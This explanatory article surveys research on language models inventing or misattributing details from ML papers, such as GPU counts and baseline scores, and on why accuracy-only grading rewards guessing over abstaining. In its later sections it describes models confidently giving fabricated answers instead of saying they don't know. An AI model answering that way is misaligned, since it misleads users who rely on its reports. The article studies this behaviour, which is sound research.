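The three newer models were much better than GPT-4o mini at finding the name. All of them lost accuracy when the count also had to be right, and GPT-5.4-mini lost so much that it was only slightly ahead of GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose DeepSeek-V3.2 for the full survey, partly because of cost. On the stricter measure its precision was 0.865, so about one in seven of its records contained an error. They don't report how many of these errors were invented values and how many were real values from the wrong experiment.

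Two people independently annotated 120 of the papers. They recorded the same GPU model for 91 per cent of them and the same number of GPUs for 87.5 per cent. Authors may use different machines for different experiments, or mention a server with eight GPUs without saying whether they used all eight. Some of the language models' apparent errors may therefore come from unclear papers.

This test is useful for measuring how well a model extracts details, but not how often it invents hardware. Most of the 400 papers came from a group whose authors had stated in a conference checklist that they reported details such as model size, computing budget or infrastructure, so most of the papers probably had something to extract.

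The finished dataset also contains numbers that no author wrote. About 1,540 papers name a GPU but give no count. For some analyses, the researchers set the count to one, the lowest possible number, and explain that the actual count may be higher. When authors wrote only "A100", which comes with either 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, a default rule could assign one version. These choices are reasonable for a statistical study. But if a language model later answers from the dataset instead of the paper, "one A100 with 40 gigabytes" could look like a reported detail unless the entry also records how those values were assigned.

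### Why "eight A100s" sounds right

The hardware that authors do report is fairly uniform. Hao and colleagues found the A100 more often than any other GPU, and the ten most common types all came from Nvidia. In Chen and colleagues' survey, the V100 was the most common from 2020 to 2022 and the A100 from 2023 to 2025.

GPU counts are also predictable. The accepted papers in Hao and colleagues' collection had a median of four GPUs, and the counts were often powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Hao and colleagues suggest this reflects how institutions buy GPU clusters, which rarely come in sets of five or seven. Among the 2025 papers that gave a count in the other survey, 36 per cent used one or two GPUs, about 52 per cent used three to eight, and 12 per cent used more than eight.

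A model's guess about hardware is hard to spot when it follows the habits of the field. "Eight A100s" is an unremarkable answer to a question about a paper from 2024. A specialist might question "seven A100s", and "eight A100s" would be impossible for a paper from 2018, because the A100 didn't exist yet.

Language models plausibly guess in this way, but this is an inference. A model learns which words tend to follow a phrase such as "we trained our model on" from papers that report their hardware. Papers that leave it out seldom say so, which gives the model few examples of the correct answer, that the paper doesn't specify the hardware. Without other information, the model should tend to name hardware that was common when the paper was written, and training that rewards answering over abstaining could strengthen this tendency.

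Neither survey tested this. A direct test would ask current models which GPUs were used in papers from different years that include no hardware details. If the inference is right, the invented answers should be mostly V100s for 2021 papers and A100s for 2024 papers, usually in quantities that are powers of two. Answers unrelated to the year would count against it. The test would also have to separate papers supplied in full from papers the model knows only by title, because a model with the full text has much better grounds for abstaining.

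Filling a gap with common practice can also be useful. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PaperRepro, an AI agent that writes code to reproduce published experiments. Authors often omit details they expect their colleagues to know, so the agent studies the code of related papers and fills some of the gaps with the conventions it finds there. On 40 test papers, its results differed from those of the official code by 10 per cent on average. An agent must choose a value for every setting to run an experiment, but someone who asks what the authors did needs to know which values came from the paper and which the agent chose.

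### The hardware behind the language models themselves

People also ask what hardware a particular language model was trained on, which developers often don't disclose. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families. They counted hardware as disclosed only if the developer gave both the type and the approximate number of units for that particular model. Nineteen releases met this standard. Developers disclosed the hardware for 10 of the 14 releases that came with substantial training code and data, but for only 9 of the 27 that came with little beyond the model itself. Nearly all the releases had a technical report, so the sample probably favours well-documented models.

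*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including developers of closed models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the criteria and the set of companies also changed. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. AI21 Labs, one of the more transparent companies, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

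Disclosure also varies within a model family. Llama 3.1 met Islam and Zaman's hardware standard, while Llama 2 did not. Islam and Zaman didn't apply information about one release to another unless the developer had made clear that it still held. A less strict language model, when asked about Llama 2, might misattribute to it the number of GPUs that trained Llama 3.1.

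## Results credited to the wrong baseline

Papers often leave out their hardware, but they nearly always report scores. A question about a baseline is hard because the results tables may contain dozens of real numbers, only one of which is the answer. *MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) recorded the results in 43 machine-learning papers, leaving out results shown only in figures. There were 83 per paper on average, and more than half belonged to baselines.

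### What a score belongs to

A baseline score belongs to a method and often to one variant of it, such as a smaller version. It also belongs to a dataset and to a split, which is one part of that dataset. Researchers usually train on one split, choose settings on a second (the validation split) and measure the final result on a third (the test split). The metric is the formula used to calculate the score. The score comes either from the authors' own run of the baseline or from a published result they copied.

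Suppose the fictional Alder paper covers two datasets, North and South, and its full results table looks like this:

| Method | North, validation accuracy | North, test accuracy | North, test F1 | South, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 73.1 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Birch (copied) | 70.6 | 68.9 | 67.1 | 78.5 |
| Birch-small (copied) | 66.3 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 74.9 |
| Cedar | 67.8 | 66.0 | 64.5 | 76.3 |

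Someone asks for Birch's test accuracy on North and how far Alder, which scored 71.3, is ahead of Birch. Each row below contains one error.

| Mistake in | Answer for Birch | Alder's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9, copied from Birch's own paper | 2.4 |
| Method | 66.0 (Cedar's score) | 5.3 |
| Variant | 64.2 (Birch-small's score) | 7.1 |
| Dataset | 78.5 (from South) | −7.2 |
| Split | 70.6 (from validation) | 0.7 |
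| Metric | 67.1 (an F1 score) | 4.2 |
| Origin | 68.9, "measured by the Alder authors" | 2.4 |

A mistake is especially hard to catch if the model takes both scores from the validation column, because the resulting lead of 2.5 points is almost right.

### Copied and rerun baselines

Technical reports often copy scores from other reports. Of the 40 that Türkoğlu reviewed, 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores, and 8 reran the comparison models under one evaluation setup. Language models coded the reports and no person has checked their coding, so the counts may be slightly off. The Mistral 7B report, one of the eight, states that its authors reran all the benchmarks, and a model can quote that statement when answering a question about the report.

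Some papers don't state where their baseline scores came from. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes a paper whose baseline results exactly match an earlier paper's on all nine datasets they share. The later paper mentions the shared datasets but not the copying, so a model that has only the later paper can at best answer that the source of the scores isn't specified.

A rerun baseline isn't necessarily more reliable, because authors may put less effort into tuning a competitor's method than their own. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected published results on learning from networks, such as the bonds in a molecule. In 67.1 per cent of the papers analysed, at least one method had a score significantly worse than one already published for it elsewhere. Ritzert measures how much this matters by comparing the correction with the method's distance from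 the best known result on the dataset:

$$\frac{|\text{score in the paper} - \text{best published score for the method}|}{|\text{score in the paper} - \text{best known result}|}$$

If another paper had Birch at 70.1 and Alder's 71.3 were the best known result, the ratio would be 1.2 divided by 2.4, or one half. The correction closed at least half the distance in 38.5 per cent of cases.

Some of these gaps may come from how Ritzert grouped the methods. Papers list GCN, a common baseline, as "GCN", "GCN*" or "GCN (tuned)", and the analysis treats all three as the same method. Even so, the correct score for GCN clearly depends on the paper. A model that gives the best published score when asked about a particular paper has credited that paper with another paper's result. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' experts also reported this error.

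### Six models reading the same tables

Ritzert used a language model to build the collection, which by 15 October 2026 held 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. The software reads each paper's LaTeX source, where table cells are clearly separated. The model first identifies which tables cover which datasets, using the introduction, the experiment section, the captions and the first row and column of each table. It then extracts the results for one dataset at a time, using a prompt that specifies the expected task, metric and split.

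Ritzert tested whether current models can copy numbers reliably by running six of them on ten papers with many results and comparing each pair of models' values for the same result. Outside a dataset called QM9, only 30 of 16,298 comparisons (about 0.2 per cent) differed by more than rounding. If one model misreads a cell, it disagrees with the other five, so six such mistakes could produce all 30 differences.

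The 30 cases involved experimental settings, method variants, and the assignment of values to rows or columns. Ritzert doesn't say how many of each there were, but in all three kinds a model seems to have taken a real number from the wrong place, as in the constructed table.

QM9 is a dataset of molecular properties, and Ritzert treated it separately because the models initially had trouble converting its units. For example, 0.043 electronvolts equals 43 millielectronvolts, so if two models read the same cell correctly but only one converted it, their values would differ by a factor of 1,000.

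The models disagreed more about which rows to extract. Ritzert prints one example, a table of 26 results on a dataset called Penn94. Three models and a person extracted all 26, and every value matched. The other three models left out the same nine rows. Ritzert thinks they mistook the variants in those rows for ablations, which the software is meant to skip. Ablations are experiments that remove or change part of a method to see what that part contributes.

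Skipping rows can make an answer wrong even if the model copies every number correctly. A method called LINKX has the highest score in the Penn94 table, at 84.71 per cent, and LINKX Minibatch has the second highest, at 84.50. The three models that skipped the Minibatch row would put MixHop second, at 83.47.

Ritzert also compared the full software with manual extraction from ten papers. The software's precision was 99.2 per cent and its recall 63.9 per cent, so nearly everything it stored was right but more than a third of the results were missing. The precision would have been lower if Ritzert hadn't first removed rows already known to be incompatible. Overly strict compatibility checks caused much of the loss. The model had found 96.1 per cent of the datasets with results, but 62.1 per cent remained after the checks.

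This caution makes sense for a public leaderboard, where a wrong entry does more harm than a missing one. It is less suitable for someone who wants to know the strongest baseline. If the omissions were random, that baseline would be missing about 36 per cent of the time.

### Why agreement between models is weaker evidence

The 16,298 comparisons are between models, so two models that make the same mistake count as agreeing. If all six models assigned a column to the same wrong dataset, each result in that column would add 15 agreements and no differences. This could easily happen because the models work from the same files, and an ambiguous heading may mislead them all in the same way. In the Penn94 example, three models agreed exactly on which nine rows to leave out, but Ritzert judged that they were wrong.

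The 0.2 per cent also excludes omissions, because a comparison needs a value from both models. A person can misread a table too, but is less likely to make the same mistakes as a model and can check a doubtful label against the text. The 99.2 per cent precision is therefore better evidence that the attributions are correct, although it comes from only ten papers.

### Finding the conditions of a score

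A score sits in one cell of a table, but its conditions may be in the row label, the column heading, the caption or a sentence several pages away. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) describes identifying the task, dataset and metric first, then matching them with a score. A program can find that a paper reports accuracy on North without identifying which number is that accuracy, or copy 68.9 without identifying what it measures.

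Earlier systems often extracted the experimental conditions and the score in separate steps. One from 2019 took a list of known combinations of task, dataset and metric, tested whether the paper supported each one, and then used bold type to find the best score. AxCell, a 2020 system, classified the cells of each table and kept the highest or lowest value, depending on the metric. More recent systems ask a language model for the conditions and the score in a single prompt. Systems that extracted only the conditions typically had an F1 above 80, and extracting the score as well usually lowered F1 considerably.

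Most of these systems kept only a paper's best result. From the Alder paper they would store 71.3 and discard Birch and Cedar, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well they handle baselines. *LAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also ignored experimental settings, which its own system records. That system left a cell empty in one leaderboard because the paper called the metric "95HD" and the leaderboard called it "HD". HD measures how far apart two outlines are, and 95HD usually leaves out the most extreme 5 per cent of distances. Copying the number would be correct only if the rest of the column also used 95HD.

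*MetaLead* does include the baselines. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 99 per cent of the scores, but its F1 for complete records was only 49. For a complete record, the model must also identify the task, training dataset, test dataset and metric, and correctly label the result as a baseline, the proposed method or a variation of that method. The model could choose names from a supplied list, and without the list its F1 fell to 25. Some of the errors without the list may only be differences in naming, such as adding "(test)" to a dataset's name.

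Timmer and colleagues also looked at the labels in records that were otherwise correct. GPT-4.1 recognised about 90 per cent of baselines and mistook fewer than 1 per cent for the proposed method. However, it labelled 11 per cent of the variations as baselines. Papers can cause such confusion themselves. One describes a method as a baseline in the text but lists it as "Ours" in the table. The records don't include method names, so the test can't show how often a model would credit one method's score to another.

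Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on 52 papers from fields such as medicine and civil engineering. The average F1 was about 65 for single facts, such as a sample size, and about 42 for linked facts, such as a group of participants with its sample size. They conclude that models have trouble linking facts. But a model that gets each of two facts right 65 per cent of the time, independently, would get both right about 42 per cent of the time, so the drop may come largely from errors in the individual facts rather than from difficulty in linking them.

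These results are much worse than Ritzert's, partly because the tasks differ. Ritzert's prompt gave the model many of the conditions, and the agreement test compared only the numbers. The other two tests required the model to find the conditions itself and get every part of a record right.

### "What did this method beat, and by how much?"

To answer this question, the model has to decide which table contains the main results, which rows are baselines and whether a higher score is better, because no single cell contains the answer. It then has to choose a baseline, because Alder's lead in test accuracy on North is 2.4 points over Birch, 5.3 over Cedar and 7.1 over Birch-small. An answer such as "Alder beats the baselines by up to 7.1 points" is true but leaves out Birch, the closest competitor.

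Models can also misread comparisons in a paper's text. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), a study of how well models extract relationships from papers, discusses a sentence reporting that a method called Struct-LP improved significantly on the baseline, "but not as well as G-Re-Rank". An older, specialised model missed that Struct-LP had performed worse than G-Re-Rank, while a larger language model got it right.

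Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often models credit results to the wrong method when they write comparisons or literature reviews, and the closest ones measure something broader. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2025) had models build tables comparing several papers, then checked how much of a human-made table each generated table preserved. With GPT-4o and a single prompt, the F1 was 39 for individual cells and 32 for relationships between two cells. With the researchers' own method, which revisits the papers in small batches, these rose to 55 and 50. Both missing columns and wrong values lower these scores, so they aren't rates of misattribution.

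*PaperAsk* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on verifying claims about papers. The models failed 12 to 18 per cent of the time when given links to the papers, and 54 to 72 per cent of the time on queries about several papers. *ScholarEval* (2025) gives examples of model-written reports that credit methods to the wrong authors, but does not report how often this happens.

A small check for *ScientistCrew* (2026) was more encouraging: people checked 618 numbers in five papers written by AI systems and found one that was wrong. Claims that went beyond the experiments were a more persistent problem, like concluding that Alder beats Birch in general after testing on two datasets. But these systems were writing up their own experiments, where misattribution typically takes a different form. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes real numbers reported for the wrong experiment, metric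 or run.

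## Why models guess details when answering from memory

A model answering from memory often lacks the detail it is asked for, and many models guess rather than decline to answer. In May 2025, Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and three colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

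Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to introduce a two-step explanation. The first stage of training produces a model that makes false statements even if all its training text is true. Later stages could teach the model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on four newer models.

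### Facts that follow no pattern

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the text never mentions someone's birthday, seeing other people's birthdays won't help the model work it out.

Kalai and colleagues relate generating statements to the simpler task of sorting them into true and false. In the sorting test, half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. Let err be the chance that the model generates a falsehood, err<sub>sort</sub> the share of statements it sorts wrongly,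 and |*V*| the number of valid statements. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

When a birthday is missing from the training text, the model has no basis for telling true statements about it from false ones, so it gets about half of them wrong. Doubling that rate gives one, so nearly every unseen birthday the model generates will be false. The second term is small here because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the 1/|*E*| threshold. Pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large mismatch could predict the text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

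The next step is to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If someone reads 100 birthday notices and 20 of them concern people who appear only once, roughly one in five of the next notices will probably concern somebody new. Kalai and colleagues use the same estimate for arbitrary facts. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

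$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here sr is the share of the *N* training examples that answer a question no other example answers, and |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of plausible wrong answers to question *c*. An "I don't know" from the model doesn't count as an error.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples about experimental scores, 20 per cent of them are the only example that answers their question, and every question has at least 500 plausible wrong answers. The second term subtracts 0.4 percentage points and the third 1.5, so a well-calibrated model (one with δ near zero) will answer at least 18 per cent of such questions wrongly. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues omit these subtractions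 in their own example, where a model that sees 20 per cent of facts only once gets at least 20 per cent of answers wrong.

In the proof, Kalai and colleagues describe a model that memorises every answer in its training text. For the remaining questions, it declines to answer as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its errors all concern facts it never saw, so the theorem doesn't mean that a model misremembers the facts it saw once. In the example above, this model's error rate would be at most about 20 per cent, close to the lower bound.

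The theorem applies only when the training text contains no errors and the questions come from the same mixture as the training examples. Each possible answer to a question must also be equally likely to be right, and the answer to one question must give no hint about the answer to another. The theorem covers only the pretrained model, before later training shapes how it responds to users.

### Do experimental details fit the theorem?

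Many experimental details appear only once in the training data. A paper may give its learning rate or number of GPUs in one line of an appendix that nobody quotes. Such details raise sr, the share of facts seen only once, and so raise the lower bound on the model's error rate. Scores fit the theorem fairly well because a question about a score has hundreds of plausible wrong answers. But scores aren't quite arbitrary, since a new method usually scores a little above its baselines.

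The proof applies less well to hardware, because authors choose from a short list of GPU types. With ten plausible wrong types, the second term is 2/10, which cancels the whole 20 per cent in the example. This is partly a weakness of the proof, because if all eleven types were equally likely, a model that guessed would still be wrong ten times out of eleven about papers it had never seen.

But some GPUs are much more common than others. Suppose 60 per cent of papers used A100s, 20 per cent V100s and 20 per cent H100s. A model that guessed in those proportions would be right 44 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²), and one that always guessed the A100 would be right 60 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the questions concern unseen papers, the overall error rate is about 11 per cent for the first model and 8 per cent for the second, instead of nearly 20. These patterns weaken the bound,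 but they also make wrong guesses look plausible.

The theorem's lower bound on errors is also weaker for widely repeated facts. Country capitals appear so often in training data that sr, the share of facts seen exactly once, is close to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models must make errors on capitals, and they rarely do. The same may be true of a famous paper, but only for the facts that people repeat. Thousands of web pages may quote its main score, while its GPU count appears only in the appendix.

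Duplicates complicate the calculation because the proof treats the training examples as independent, and a paper posted on three websites is really one example. If every paper in the collection appeared three times, sr would be zero, even though the collection would still be missing just as many papers.

Repetition in the training text doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Authors advertise their publications on web pages, CVs and preprint servers, so most references should appear more than once, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model could likewise misstate a GPU count that appeared many times in its training text.

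### Fields with less text to learn from

If missing facts cause errors, models should do worse in fields with less text online. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) provides indirect evidence, because it tests references rather than experimental details. Naser asked ten models for papers on about a hundred topics in four fields, then looked for each reference in three databases.

| Field | References that Naser classed as hallucinated |
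|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

Naser's explanation is that AI research is widely available on preprint servers and blogs, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Requests for recent papers also had a higher rate (74.1 per cent) than requests for foundational ones (55.0 per cent), which fits this explanation because older papers have had more time to be mentioned.

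However, Naser inferred how much training text each field had rather than measuring it. The matching was also so strict that, by Naser's own classification, 58.3 per cent of the "hallucinated" references were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold. If such near misses are more common in structural engineering, part of the gap comes from the matching.

The figures for the fields may also mix two tasks. Across the whole audit, about 42 per cent of references counted as hallucinated, which is lower than the rate for either recent or foundational papers, so the total seems to include references that models picked from a list Naser supplied. Naser also left out specialised reasoning models and top systems such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, so the rates may not apply to them.

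The prompt made it hard for the models to abstain because it required them to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed. A model that was confident of only five could not follow both instructions.

Naser found that agreement between models is a useful check on references. Titles given by only one model matched a real paper 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent for titles given by three or more. This check would probably work less well for hardware, because different models are unlikely to invent the same title, but several could easily guess the A100.

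### Adding facts by further training

A developer can try to fill the gaps by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. The full set had only 1,260 pairs, and the library's function names were probably new to the model.

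The fine-tuned model answered about 80 per cent of the test questions correctly, but the test questions closely resembled the training questions. Nearly half of its correct answers added details that the reference answers didn't contain. Its answers were on average almost twice as long as the reference answers, and longer answers give a model more opportunities to include something false.

Porwal and colleagues then tested 39 function names in stages, dropping any name that failed a stage. They classed 23 names as common, meaning that the name suggests what the function does, as with `cancel_job`. The other 16, classed as uncommon, were less revealing. The model could describe 20 of the common functions but only 3 of the uncommon ones. When the researchers described a task and asked for the right function, the model named 9 of the 20 and none of the 3. The study's headline figure of 0 per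 cent for uncommon names is therefore based on only three names.

Only one of the nine passed the next test, in which the model had to pick the right name from several similar ones. The model had apparently worked out what `cancel_job` does from the words in its name. An experimental detail is more like an uncommon function name, because a model can't work out from the name "Alder" how many GPUs the authors used. Porwal and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

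Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained models on 8,000 simple facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't, and set aside other known facts as a test. In the main 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the test facts rose to 93 per cent while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78 per cent as it absorbed the new facts. In a run without new facts, accuracy ended at about 96 per cent.

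The drop has at least three possible explanations. Training on answers may teach a model to answer whether or not it knows. The model may also run out of capacity to store facts, or new facts may interfere with old ones that it represents in a similar way. To tell these explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues made up places and assigned them to countries. Some places had city-like names, such as Bergadena, and others had codes, such as `Loc_fcfb46ee`. A million city-like names reduced accuracy on the old facts by 39 points, whereas a million codes reduced it by at most 4.

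The first two explanations predict similar damage from both kinds of name, so interference is probably the main cause. A further test with 10,000 new places supports this: the model forgot more when the new names were closer to real cities in its internal representations. Forgetting ranged from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 points for the most city-like names.

Machine-learning methods often have similar names, like the fictional Birch and Birch-small, so training a model on new papers might blur its memory of older results. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this. They measured only what models forgot, so the first explanation could still apply to papers a model never learned.

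Self-distillation was the best remedy in their tests. They saved a copy of the model once it had learned the question format, then continued training while penalising the model for drifting from the copy's probabilities. The loss on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between words, also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1 per cent of the new ones, so this method isn't useful for teaching a model about new papers.

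### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

A model that lacks a fact can avoid an error by declining to answer. Most tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 30 per cent sure that a paper used A100s and has no better candidate. Its expected score is 0.30 if it answers and zero if it declines. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses gets about 300 right and 700 wrong, for an accuracy of 30 per cent, while one that always declines makes no errors but has an accuracy of zero.

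A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*, the right penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). An answer with a probability *p* of being correct then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. The model that is 30 per cent sure can expect 0.30 − 0.70 × 3 = −1.8 points if it answers, so it should decline.

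| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Expected score if 30% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, although its formula gives 3. A model that quoted the paper faithfully would therefore give the wrong penalty. The *Nature* version has the correct number.

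Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still rank below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores influence which data, methods and models developers choose, so the tests can encourage guessing even if no developer wants it.

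Accuracy can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

### How often models decline

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues report SimpleQA scores for four leading models from late 2025, with no penalty and with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. If *a* is the first score and *s* the second, the model declined a share 1 − 2*a* + *s* of the questions. I calculated the percentages below this way, and they may be off by a point or two because of rounding. The last two columns are for a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and declines if they disagree.

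| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions and had the lowest accuracy. With a penalty of 1, it scored about the same as GPT-5 and Grok 4. The consistency check removed about two thirds of the other three models' errors and a third of Claude's, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

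Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. With the rule stated, the consistency check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with a stated penalty of 3, the one in the A100 example, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

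How often models guess also depends heavily on the type of question. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026), researchers gave 57 models 200 made-up microbe names to classify and explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5 correctly gave "NA" for 97.5 per cent of the names and Grok 4 for 96.0 per cent, although both answered more than nine in ten SimpleQA questions. Across all 57 models, 33.6 per cent of responses classified a made-up species, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 92 per cent.

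Offering "NA" as an ordinary answer probably helped, and a made-up species may be easier to recognise as unknown than a missing fact about a real one. A question about the GPUs used for a real paper is closer to SimpleQA, because it asks about something that exists and doesn't offer "NA" as an answer unless the person asking adds that the paper may not name the GPUs.

### Objections to the account

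OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the research, that the theorem doesn't make hallucinations inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, and the theorem's lower bound doesn't rule that out, because the program declines to answer much more often than ordinary text does and so isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense.

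OpenAI disagrees with those who expect more accurate models to solve the problem, arguing that some questions have no available answer, however large the model or good its search tools. For example, if a GPU count was never published, a model cannot learn it from any amount of training text. Searching helps when the answer exists somewhere, but when a search finds nothing, a model graded only on accuracy can still score better by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

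Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their proposal. People rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a test that states a threshold is less like ordinary use. Grading answers only as correct, wrong or declined is also crude, because none of those grades properly fits "probably A100s", or "Nvidia GPUs" when the model is confident of the manufacturer but not the type.

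It is also unclear how much grading contributes to the guessing. Kalai and colleagues changed the prompts and the scoring in their experiment but didn't retrain the models. Their results show which behaviour each scoring rule rewards, but training two otherwise identical models under different rules and comparing how often they guess would give stronger evidence. All four models came from companies that compete on much the same tests, yet they declined between 1 and 33 per cent of the questions, so the companies' own training choices evidently matter too.

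### Errors about facts a model knows

Models make mistakes about facts they can state correctly, as well as facts they lack or are unsure of. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out, and the model must choose between the two names. In a simplified example, the model must choose whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. It may choose Einstein because it associates him so strongly with relativity.

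Hu and colleagues tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning, and found error rates from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent. More reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 per cent, but it barely helped GPT-5.2 and made Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly worse. The researchers also asked separately about the two facts needed to choose between the scientists. Depending on the model and the level of reasoning, the model answered both facts correctly in 36 to 80 per cent of its errors, and got both wrong in at most 5.5 per cent.

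Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations common in the training text, which can override a decisive fact in the question. They couldn't inspect the training text, so they compared the scientists' fame using their Wikipedia pages. Fame alone didn't explain the errors, because every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was more famous. The researchers suspect that more specific associations, such as between a person and an award, cause the errors.

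A question about baselines can require a similar comparison. A model might give the correct scores for Birch and Cedar when asked about each, yet name the wrong one as the runner-up. This is an inference from a test that asked models about scientists and didn't give them the option of declining.

A penalty for wrong answers may do little to prevent such errors, because it works only if the model can detect its own uncertainty. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues tried three standard measures of uncertainty on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the measures were higher for the wrong answer only 53 to 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

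Supplying the facts worked much better. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate was 3.4 per cent, and six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level made no errors.

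## Inventing answers with the document supplied

The profiles that Hu and colleagues supplied contained the facts needed to answer. But if a paper doesn't name the GPUs used, a model has to detect that the detail is missing and report that. JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI ran two large studies of how often models fail to do this when given the documents.

### Documents written from an answer key

For most tests of this kind, people read existing documents, write questions and record the answers, and often a second language model judges the replies. This is slow, the judge makes mistakes, and the models may have seen the documents in training. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes a test called RIKER that starts with the answers instead. It first fills a database with made-up people, companies, dates and amounts. A program then turns the entries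 into commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, using templates with varied wording and order, so no language model writes any of the text. The same agent can close a lease, file a report about it and later receive an evaluation, as in a real company.

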